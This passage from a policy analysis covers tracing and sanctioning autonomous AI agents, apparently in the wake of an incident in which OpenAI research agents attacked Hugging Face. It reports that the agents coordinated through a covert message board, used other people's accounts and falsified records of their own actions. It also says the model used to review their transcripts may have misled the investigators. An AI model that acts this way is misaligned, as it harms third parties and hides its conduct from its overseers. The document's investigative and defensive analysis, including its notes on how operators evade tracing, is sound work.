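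OpenAI discovered its agents' role largely by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's network that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would never have come. An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal software store as a message board, but the on-call team allowed the run to continue. OpenAI was both vendor and operator and held the agents' transcripts, yet it still needed a week from the end of the attack to learn that its own agents had carried it out. An authority should expect a longer wait when the vendor and the operator are different companies and the operator wants to stay unknown.

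The visible evidence also pointed to the wrong people. The agents had used the accounts of Hugging Face users, the storage account of another company's customer, and a computing environment someone had rented from the cloud provider Modal. An authority that froze every account in the victim's logs on 14 July would have frozen the accounts of several other victims.

### Sorting 700 attackers from 1,200 agents

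After OpenAI had identified itself, it was still unclear which of the tens of thousands of agents it launched had taken part. The best account of how the agents were sorted is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a colleague from another group, Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

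The attackers had found one another on an improvised message board, where they wrote messages as folder names in a shared software store. Over about five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

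A cruder search worked much better. OpenAI pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts: 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. METR then drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that posted each one. It found a likely author for six of the other seven and none for the remaining message.

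Not every agent on the board was involved, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flag any agent that attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. It flagged roughly 700 agents.

The figure of 700 is much less certain than the 1,200, because the criterion is broad and some of the 700 may have joined in only briefly. The investigators describe the AI's work as often unreliable, and they could check only a small part of it by hand. A similar search for agents that had falsified records of their own actions found 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total, although all of these were small tests. That search also missed cases the investigators already knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the attackers, so it was judging copies of itself, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the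 investigators. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the removals marked in the text.

On 13 July, nineteen agents made themselves identifiable to the others by publishing cryptographic keys and signing about 430 messages. Readers could then check that messages signed with the same key came from the same key holder. An investigator could use such signatures too, but the signed messages made up less than 1% of the board.

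The line between the 700 agents and the other 500 matters very little to an authority in this case, because all 1,200 had the same operator and a listing would have named OpenAI whatever the count. OpenAI also acted without waiting for the count. By 23 July, before the outside investigators had started, it had shut down the work of the whole family of research models and locked away their weights. It found one more running version on 29 July. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market with its usual safeguards.

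The line would matter a great deal if each of the 1,200 agents had belonged to a different customer, because about 500 customers would then depend on an AI's reading of very long transcripts to stay off the list. That reading cost around $400,000 in computing credits, and it was possible only because OpenAI invited the investigators in and twice invited them back.

### Planting a signal for the vendor to find

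The two companies connected their investigations because the same few identifiers happened to turn up in both. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to create such an identifier on purpose. An agent that runs on a vendor's model must send much of what it reads to that model, so the text ends up in the vendor's log. If an authority places distinctive text where the agent will encounter it and notes when the agent reads it, the vendor can search its log for the session that received it. The authority could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable body acting for the victims.

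The authority first has to reach the agent. If the agent answers messages or phone calls, the authority can write or call. Otherwise, the authority must guess where the agent will go next, perhaps to a page it keeps checking or to the next company in a series, and leave the signal there with a device that records when it is read. A wrong guess wastes time but implicates nobody, because a signal that no agent reads produces no match.

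The authority then sends each vendor the signals and a narrow time window. If the agent read the content at time τ, the window runs from τ − δ to τ + δ, where δ allows for queueing delays and clock differences. The vendor checks every session active in the window and ranks those that match. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the candidates to the authority under legal process. The authority never sees unrelated customers' text, and nobody has to issue agents IDs beforehand.

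An exact-text signal is a string that would not otherwise occur, such as an invented reference number, and the vendor finds it by plain text search. The rival in the freight example could add a fictitious booking number to its price page. Ordinary processing can destroy the string, however. Speech recognition may garble a code that a caller reads out, and a browsing agent may summarise a page and omit the code before its main model sees the text.

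A meaning-based signal is a property of the content, such as a caller's anger or the purpose and layout of a web page. It usually remains after the content is transcribed or summarised. The vendor cannot detect anger by searching for a string, so it runs each session through a classifier, a small program trained to recognise the property.

Many callers are angry, so a single property like anger doesn't identify anyone. The authority therefore secretly draws *k* properties at random from a longer list and plants all of them. The vendor reports a session if the classifier finds at least *m* of the *k* properties in it. An authority can draw five properties from a list of 30 in 142,506 ways.

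The test on hacking agents shows why the rule filters out most innocent sessions. An ordinary session in that test triggered 6.3 of the 28 classifiers on average, so it would match about 5 × 6.3/28, or 1.1, of the signals in a random set of five. It would seldom match the required four by chance. Raising *m* makes it even less likely that the search will wrongly identify an innocent session or account as the target (a false match). But the classifiers miss some planted signals, so the search also misses more culprits as *m* rises.

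### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking agents. For the conversations, a language model wrote 200,000 synthetic exchanges of twelve turns each, covering 41 everyday situations. The signals were 30 writing patterns, and to plant each one, a model rewrote one of the user's turns. The researchers used about 180,000 unmarked conversations to measure false matches.

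The web test simulated an agent that collects pages. The researchers had 10,000 real English pages where they could plant signals and about 200,000 others without signals. In the third test, an agent built on a small open model tried to break into fifteen practice websites. That test had only 150 unmarked sessions for measuring false matches, so each false match changes the rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

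Exact-text signals worked almost perfectly when the operator didn't try to remove them. The search recovered every planted code that reached the model, in both the conversations and the practice websites. On web pages, each reported kind of visible code reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first extracted the page's content.

The next table gives the results for meaning-based signals, with a looser and a stricter rule for each setting.

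| Setting | Rule | Marked sessions or pages recovered | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Hacking agents | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Hacking agents | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.80% |

The last row looks odd because a rule requiring all seven signals recovered slightly more than one requiring four of five. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers ran no comparison at equal length, so the recovery rates there may partly reflect the extra text. The conversation figures are the firmest, but one small model wrote all the conversations. Real customers write in more varied ways, so a vendor's actual false-match rate could be higher or lower.

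An operator who deliberately evades tracing lowers recovery, slightly in some settings and severely in others, but the evasion also tends to damage the agent's own work.

A search can also pick up somebody else's signals. When the researchers searched marked conversations using the wrong secret set, 1.9% of the conversations matched under a five-out-of-nine rule. If several authorities planted signals at the same vendor, some would find one another's targets.

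### One culprit among 100,000 sessions

A false-match rate of 1.5% produces many false matches when the vendor checks everyone who was online. Suppose that 100,000 sessions were active in the window and one belongs to the culprit. The looser conversation rule has a 96.4% chance of listing the culprit's session, but it would also list about 1,500 innocent ones. The stricter rule reduces the innocent sessions to about 200, but the chance of listing the culprit's falls to 79%.

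The authority could run the strict search twice, with a new secret set each time, and keep only the sessions that match in both rounds. If the rounds are independent, the expected number of innocent sessions kept is 100,000 × 0.002 × 0.002, or 0.4. The culprit's session matches both times with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or about 62%.

| Search | Chance that the culprit is listed | Innocent sessions expected | Culprit's expected share of the list |
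|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5, once | 96.4% | 1,500 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 6 of 9, once | 79% | 200 | about 1 in 250 |
| 6 of 9, twice, if independent | 62% | 0.4 | about 3 in 5 |

Even the double search can point to the wrong customer. It will often return exactly one session, and on these figures that session would be the culprit's about four times in five. The rest of the time, the search would have missed the culprit and matched an innocent customer twice. An official could easily mistake a single result for proof. About one search in four would return nothing.

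The arithmetic assumes that the rounds are independent. The experiments did not test this assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. A company that runs a complaints line has angry, repetitive callers every day, so its sessions would show many of the thirty patterns in both rounds. A new secret set helps only partly, because a session with fifteen of the patterns is more likely to match any set than a session with three. If the same 200 sessions matched every time, a second round would clear none of them. The number of innocent sessions that still match after two rounds therefore lies between 0.4 and 200.

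The second round may also catch the agent in a new session. The vendor would then have to compare accounts, which makes false matches more likely for large customers. If its sessions match independently, an account with 1,000 sessions in the window has about an 86% chance of at least one false match under the strict rule. It would turn up in both rounds about three times in four, so an authority that relied on accounts alone would repeatedly flag the vendor's largest customers.

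The size of the window matters just as much. With 1,000 active sessions instead of 100,000, one strict search would return about two innocent sessions. An authority that knows the time of reading to the second would therefore get far fewer innocent sessions than one that knows only the hour. The result also depends on asking the right vendor, because a vendor of the same size that never hosted the agent would still return about 200 names.

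A long random code is very unlikely to turn up by accident, so a match shows almost beyond doubt that the session read the planted text. It does not show that the session did the harm, because a search engine's crawler or a customer's research assistant may have read the same page. An exact match from a private conversation is therefore better evidence than one from a public website.

### What a list of candidates can justify

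Chocron and colleagues call for a review through the vendor's abuse process or a legal process before anyone acts on a match, and for thresholds that reflect the harm a false match would do. Some responses do almost no harm to an innocent customer. For example, the authority can ask the vendor to preserve the logs of all 200 candidates, and the vendor can examine them. In the freight example, the right session would contain the rival's price pages and the model's instructions for getting at them. Such material could support a listing. The search only narrows down where the vendor has to look for it, and even then, staff may read the private work of 200 customers to find one.

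A temporary hold is harder to justify, because it interrupts people's work. Let *c* be the harm a hold does to one innocent customer, and *H* the harm it prevents if the culprit is among those held. After one strict search, holding everyone on the list is worthwhile on average only if 0.79*H* exceeds 200*c*, so the harm prevented must be about 250 times the harm a hold does to one innocent customer. After two independent strict searches, 0.62*H* must exceed only 0.4*c*, and almost any serious harm would meet that condition. A pause of a few hours while someone reads the logs would then be reasonable. It would also be reasonable after one search if the agent were about to do something very destructive.

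No list of this kind can by itself justify a sanctions listing or an asset freeze. After one strict search, more than 99% of the sessions on it are innocent. Even a correct match shows only that a session took in certain content. The authority would still have to show that the session carried out the act and that the account holder controlled the session. Somebody may have stolen the account, or text on a web page may have hijacked an honest operator's agent. A sanctions listing can last for years and applies at every bank that screens against it, so it needs evidence about the act and the person.

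### Where the search fails

The protocol depends entirely on the vendor. Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches honestly and keeps the request secret from the operator, and they do not analyze colluding vendors. A vendor in another country may ignore the request, and any vendor has a commercial reason to protect its customers. In the Hugging Face case, the vendor, OpenAI, would have had to report itself. It would also have had to search the logs of its internal research, since a search of customer accounts could have returned only innocent ones. OpenAI came forward within a day of making the connection, but an authority cannot count on vendors to do so.

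Investigators also have little time, because the protocol assumes that vendors keep their logs only for a limited period, and the search for meaning-based signals needs a short-lived store of material for the classifiers. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations seven days after the attack ended. By then, a store that kept material for only a few hours would have been empty. An authority that takes weeks to name a target, as the Treasury did in the Haitian case, should ask vendors to preserve their logs before it decides anything else.

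An agent that has finished its job will not read a newly planted signal. A victim could perhaps instead use something the agent had already read, such as a genuine booking number and the time, to the second, when the server sent it, because Chocron and colleagues count any stretch of text as an exact signal if it is long enough and unique within the window. Their tests used planted signals, so how often this would work is unknown.

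An agent may also use several vendors. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who combined tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into several Mexican government bodies. A signal reaches only the vendor whose model reads it. In the freight example, a code on the rival's price page would reach the first vendor, while a code in a customer's email would reach the second. Both accounts belong to the broker, so either would identify it. But if the agent had bought its emails from an outside writing service, the code in the email would lead to that service's account instead of the broker's.

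Resellers may add another step. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to models through its own accounts, so the company that runs the model may know the reseller but not the reseller's customer. The authority would then have to repeat its request to the reseller before the reseller's log expires too. Each additional vendor also produces more false matches. Under the strict rule, ten vendors with 100,000 active sessions each would return about 2,000 innocent sessions, and if the agent used only one vendor, the other nine lists would contain only innocent sessions.

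A successful search leads only to an account, which may be one of many that a single customer opened under false names. If the operator runs the model on a private machine, the search cannot begin because no vendor has a log to search.

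## Reaching copies that no vendor hosts

The freight broker's agent might run on a model whose developer published the weights and does not know who has them. The authority faces the same problem if the weights were stolen. In either case, it can still test whether a running system derives from a particular set of weights, and it can ask whoever supplies the system's computing power who is paying for it.

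### Recognising a model from its answers

Investigators often can't inspect the machine on which a suspect system runs. They can only send the system messages and read its replies, which researchers call black-box access. This can be enough to recognize a copy of a known model, because a model and its modified copy will choose the same word to continue an ambiguous sentence more often than two unrelated models will.

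The simplest lineage test counts those agreements. *Stemma* (2026) uses one such test as a baseline for a newer method, scoring a suspect by the share of prompts on which its continuation matches the source model's. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena compared suspects with a baseline of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, their test found 80% to 90% of those derived from a given source, and 5% to 10% of the models it flagged were false matches. That share would be higher in a search where real descendants were rarer. The models tested were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, while the largest open-weight models have a trillion or more.

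*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) replaces ordinary prompts with ones engineered to make the source model consistently prefer one word of a pair. An investigator sends the same prompts to the suspect model several times, notes which word comes up more often in each pair, and counts how many preferences the two models share.

Suppose the fingerprint has 100 pairs and an unrelated model agrees on each with probability one half. It would agree on about 50, and the chance of it agreeing on 80 or more would be below one in a billion. But real models learn from much the same text and share many preferences, so an unrelated model may agree far more than half the time. The researchers therefore set their thresholds using models that did not derive from the source. They tested five source models against about 700 suspects, and their method outperformed several earlier ones. They also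 designed the prompts so that the preferences would survive later changes to the model.

All of these tests work only if the suspect answers the investigator's prompts. A public chat service will answer them, but a fraud ring's telephone agent may never receive them in a usable form, and a freight-booking agent may ignore an email full of odd questions. An operator who expects a test can also filter out such prompts.

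If the police seize the machine, they can compare the weights directly. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint that depends only on the weights, using their singular values and eigenvalues. A model's weights are large tables of numbers, and singular values measure how strongly each table stretches its input in different directions. Shuffling a table's rows does not change its singular values, so an operator can't disguise a copy that way. Earlier methods of this kind often failed when someone deliberately changed the weights, or produced many false matches.

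### Models trained on the listed model's answers

A developer can also copy much of a model's ability without its weights by training another model, called the student, on its answers, a process known as distillation. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were distilling leading US models on an industrial scale, and linked six companies to the activity, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The student need not contain any of the original's weights, so comparing the two models' files may not reveal the copying, and a test has to look for what the student learned.

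In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) trained two groups of small models for comparison, one distilled from a teacher model's written reasoning and the other trained only on reference answers. The investigator measures how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning and checks which group it resembles. With one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, and suspects built on Llama-3.2-3B, the test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02.

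That level allows about 20 false matches in a search of 1,000 independent models. A suspect that learned from some other model's reasoning is harder to classify, because the comparison group contains only models that were never trained on any reasoning. The test might mistake such a suspect for the teacher's student.

Vendors can prepare for distillation by watermarking their models' text with a secret key, because a model trained on that text may pick up a trace of the watermark. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for the trace by ranking the vendor's key against a bank of 1,000 keys. On undistilled models, the share of false matches was close to the chosen threshold, such as 5%. The error rate is therefore predictable, but ranking among 1,000 keys can't establish a false-match rate much below one in 1,000. At that rate, a search through 100,000 unrelated models could still falsely flag about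 100.

Distillation also makes it unclear what a listing covers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model it had made by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1 model. A weights test would trace the released model to Meta, while a distillation test might trace it to DeepSeek. An authority that lists a model family has to state whether the listing includes models distilled from that family. Otherwise, two banks acting in good faith will read the entry differently.

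Even a perfect match identifies only the model, not the operator, and it reveals little about the goals of this particular copy.

### What the supplier of computing power knows

Renting a server leaves a payment trail, unlike downloading a file. If an address in the rival's logs belongs to a cloud company, the authority can ask the company who was renting that server at the time, even without knowing which model was running on it. The answer is only as reliable as the company's identity check at sign-up.

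In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that sell computing power to check their customers' identities, as banks do. They wanted a threshold high enough to cover only the development of the most capable models. Providers would keep records on customers above it and report high-risk ones.

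In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and network addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule appears never to have taken effect. The identity records would have been more useful than the training reports for tracing a single rogue agent, because running an agent takes far less computing power than training its model.

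American policy then concentrated on China. Guidance from May 2025 treated a cloud company's purchase of advanced chips to train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip exports to China if the recipient checked its customers and kept unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

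On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, released a broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a large amount of computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

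"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips at full power, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A server with eight H100s has about 1% of that and can run many open-weight models.

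Private companies do most of the checking, as they do with financial sanctions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre withholds this information, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives the exporter a strong reason to press the data centre for answers.

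The rule may face a legal challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. A company challenging the rule could cite both facts.

The same rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would go further by requiring exported chips to have a means of verifying their location. Such measures can reveal that a shipment is missing, but not how a customer uses chips that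 are where they should be.

Much AI use escapes these measures. The November rule doesn't cover a fraud ring based in Ohio, however many chips it rents, or one based in China that rents only one server. A small model running on a laptop or on a server bought years ago has no cloud supplier. An agent running on hijacked machines appears in a supplier's records under the victim's name.

### DeepSeek, banned by name

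The United States came closest to listing a model family in 2026, when it banned DeepSeek's products from government systems. The Department of Homeland Security signed its order on 24 July and made it public in October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Civilian agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove what they already had. They also had to remove other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not freeze any assets, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek's models, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

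The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the three orders define the banned products differently, and that the civilian order reaches furthest into other companies' software. A contractor that serves both kinds of agency could therefore be allowed to use a product under one contract but not under another.

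Homeland Security's main concern was that data from American officials could reach servers in China, where the government has broad access to private companies' systems. That is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's own app, but a weaker reason to ban a downloaded copy on an agency's own machine, which need not send anything to China. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed the "over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

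Finding DeepSeek inside other companies' products depends largely on asking. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" that covers their subcontractors and, within three business days, report anything they find. The standard contract clause defines this inquiry as a search of information the company already has and does not require an audit. A contractor whose software supplier never mentioned DeepSeek may therefore have nothing to report.

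There seems to be no public account of how these searches have gone. Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, said that the wording raised "significant questions about software provenance" and that the requirements would have to be clear and technically enforceable. Lineage tests could help, because an agency can send prompts to a product it has bought. But the agency would first have to decide whether "developed using" covers a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or a program whose author used DeepSeek to write some of the code, which no test of the finished program is likely to reveal.

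### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon had much less trouble identifying its target when it banned Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove the company from the government's supply chain. Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March, and the department then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products from its systems within 180 days.

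Anthropic sued in two courts because he had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on four of its five claims. She found that one designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of Anthropic's technology, which the company could have corrected if given the chance.

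On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes the difference to the wording of the laws. The California case concerned a law about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may manipulate how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that the company would design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered authorised.

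Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) argued that the court's record since 2018 made a rehearing likely. For now, the ban still applies to Defense Department work, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

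The two sides argued about whether Anthropic deserved the label, but its identity was never in doubt. Anthropic is a registered company, and it has not published Claude's weights, so a customer whose account is closed cannot download a copy. Again, the difficulty is finding the model inside other companies' software. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models risk breaching their contracts while the ban lasts, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and some may not know that a tool they bought uses Claude. Their suppliers at least have bills from Anthropic or a reseller to check, whereas a supplier that downloaded DeepSeek's weights for free may have none.

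### One listed model, three users

Suppose an authority lists an open-weight model and orders everyone in its jurisdiction to stop using it. A hospital runs an unmodified copy on its own servers to summarise patients' notes. A fraud ring has trained another copy on telephone scams and runs it on an eight-chip server rented under a stolen name. The freight agent has lost its accounts with both vendors and now runs a third copy on a server rented in the name of the broker, which has turned out to be a front.

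| User | Can a lineage test reach it? | What the supplier of computing power knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Yes, because the hospital will cooperate | It sold the servers and may know nothing more |
| Fraud ring | Probably only after the police seize the server | An account, a payment method and a false name |
| Freight agent | Perhaps, if it answers the investigator's prompts | An account, a payment method and the broker's name |

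The people most likely to obey an order to stop would be those the authority had least reason to stop. The hospital would tell the inspector which model it uses and would probably comply, while the fraud ring would ignore the order. The agent could also switch to an unlisted model and take its notes along, so the listing would no longer cover it.

A more accurate test would not solve this. Suppose 500 organisations run the listed model and only the fraud ring and the freight agent have done anything wrong. A perfectly accurate test would identify all 500, including 498 that are innocent. To find the other two, the authority needs evidence of what each user did.

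The computing supplier can help with that if the victims have logs. The rival company could trace the break-in to an address at a cloud company, which could then find the account that rented the machine. The cloud company could shut down that server and leave the hospital alone, and nobody would have to list the model. It could do the same for the fraud ring if a victim's records led to the ring's server.

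The account records would not show which of the two servers was running an autonomous agent and which was a tool for human criminals, because in both cases the cloud company has a paying customer who rents one machine. To tell the servers apart, an investigator would have to read the instructions and notes stored on them, and copy those files before anyone wiped the machines. After the shutdown, the fraud ring or the agent could rent another server the same day under a different name.

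## Looking through human and corporate fronts

The freight agent now rents its server in the name of the broker. The broker is a *front*, meaning a person or company that holds assets or signs contracts for a hidden party. An authority could freeze the broker's account, but the hidden party could be using another company next week. The authority needs to know who is behind the broker and what else that party holds. Sanctions officials have faced this problem with human targets for decades, and they usually start by finding out who owns the company.

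### Half the shares

American banks apply the ownership test in *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that runs American sanctions. If blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the company counts as blocked too, even if it isn't on a sanctions list.

Suppose two listed men each own 25% of a shipping company, and unlisted investors own the rest. Since 2014, OFAC has added such stakes together, so the company is blocked, although neither man could win a shareholders' vote alone.

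Suppose a listed woman owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B. Her stake makes A a blocked person, and A's stake makes B one too, although her share of B's profits is only a quarter. In a chain of ten companies, each owning half of the next, all ten would be blocked, even though she would be entitled to less than a thousandth of the last company's profits.

OFAC does not treat a company as blocked if a listed man owns only 49% of it, even if he runs it from day to day and makes every decision. It advises Americans to be careful with such a company, because it may list the company later. Americans still cannot legally deal with him through an intermediary, so a sale to the company is illegal if the goods are really for him.

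The rule is crude, but a bank clerk with reliable ownership records can apply it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a similar test for export controls in its Affiliates Rule. Until then, the restrictions on a parent company did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless the subsidiary was also listed. The new rule would extend them to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Stakes of 30% and 20% would together meet that threshold, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains, but control through board seats would not count.

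The Affiliates Rule is suspended through 10 January 2027. The Bureau first suspended it in November 2025, after a trade agreement with China, and extended the suspension on 9 November 2026. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the Bureau neither withdrew nor revised the rule, so it will return when the suspension ends unless the Bureau acts again.

### Control without ownership

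Some sanctioned people have given their property away on paper but continued to use it. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes an oligarch who moved his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. Another, Vladimir Potanin, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his four young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped their money from moving through American banks, before adding them to its sanctions list in June 2024.

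OFAC advises companies to look for signs that a transfer changed nothing. The price may be too low, or the new owner may be a relative or know nothing about the business. The transfer may have come just before or after the listing. The most telling sign is that the old owner still uses the property or makes the decisions. OFAC treats none of these signs as conclusive and wants companies to weigh all the circumstances.

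The advisory is not legally binding, but firms that deal with a listed person's proxy can face large fines. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $215,988,868 for managing an oligarch's investment through his nephew, whom it knew to be his proxy, and for failing to comply with a subpoena.

The law firm Davis Polk objects that OFAC has blurred a rule whose main merit was clarity. Companies could once rely on the ownership percentage, but now they must also judge who has influence. Rich people set up trusts for their children for many reasons, and an honest sale may well happen close to a sanctions listing because the listing forced it. OFAC gives no example of a company examining such signs and correctly deciding that the property was not blocked. A cautious bank will therefore refuse some lawful business, which is a drawback of any test based on control.

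European law has long included a test of control. EU guidance adds listed owners' stakes together, as OFAC does, but it also covers companies that a listed person controls, for example through the power to appoint most of the board or the right to use the company's assets. The UK's Russia regulations of 2019 cover a company if a listed person holds more than half of its shares or votes, or can appoint most of its board. They also cover it if the person could reasonably be expected to get its affairs run as he wishes, by whatever means.

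| Case | US 50 percent rule | UK regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed owners with 25% each | Blocked | Not frozen on ownership alone, because even their combined stakes come to only half |
| Listed person owns half of A, which owns half of B | A and B both blocked | Neither frozen on ownership alone, because half is not more than half, but control may cover both |
| Listed person owns 49% and runs the company | Not automatically blocked | Frozen, because he controls it |

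"By whatever means" can be read very broadly. In October 2023 the English Court of Appeal remarked, in a case between the Mints family and a Russian bank, that President Putin arguably controlled every company in Russia. A month later, in *Litasco v Der Mond Oil*, the High Court took a narrower view and considered only the influence a person already has, not influence he could acquire.

The narrower reading would matter for AI because a vendor could change the model behind any customer's agent at any time. On the broad reading, the vendor might therefore control thousands of businesses it has never heard of. An authority investigating the freight broker needs to know who is directing the broker now.

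### A7's hired companies

A7 is a Russian payment network that serves customers whom sanctions have shut out of ordinary banking. The Russian state-owned bank Promsvyazbank and the fugitive Moldovan oligarch Ilan Shor created it in late 2024, according to The Insider. When a customer needs to pay a foreign supplier, A7 names a company in a third country as the payer on the paperwork, so the supplier's bank sees an ordinary trade payment from, say, Dubai. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) calls these companies subagents.

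National Law Review's *Targeting Iran Finance, Treasury Sanctions Russia-Linked Sanctions Evasion A7 Network* reports that by June 2026 A7 had hundreds of subagents, with accounts at about 435 financial institutions in at least 83 countries. FinCEN found that the subagents had processed more than $17 billion in total between January 2025 and June 2026, but did not claim that all of it went to Iran, the main subject of the Treasury's announcement. A7 claimed a volume of more than 7.5 trillion rubles, or about $90 billion, as of January 2026. The two figures cover different periods and A7 may have exaggerated, but the gap suggests that investigators have seen only part of the transactions.

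The subagents' dealings with other suspects helped expose them. One subagent and a sister company had received nearly $140 million from entities linked to Iranian sanctions evasion, according to the Treasury statement reported in Shafaq News' *US targets A7 network over Iran sanctions evasion*. Another subagent had sent about $1.6 million to a company linked to weapons procurement.

FinCEN also gave banks a list of warning signs. A subagent may handle large sums soon after it is formed, trade in goods that do not fit its supplier's business, or report prices that nobody would pay. Some English invoices contained stray Cyrillic letters. An honest company might show any one of these signs, so FinCEN told banks to consider all the facts together.

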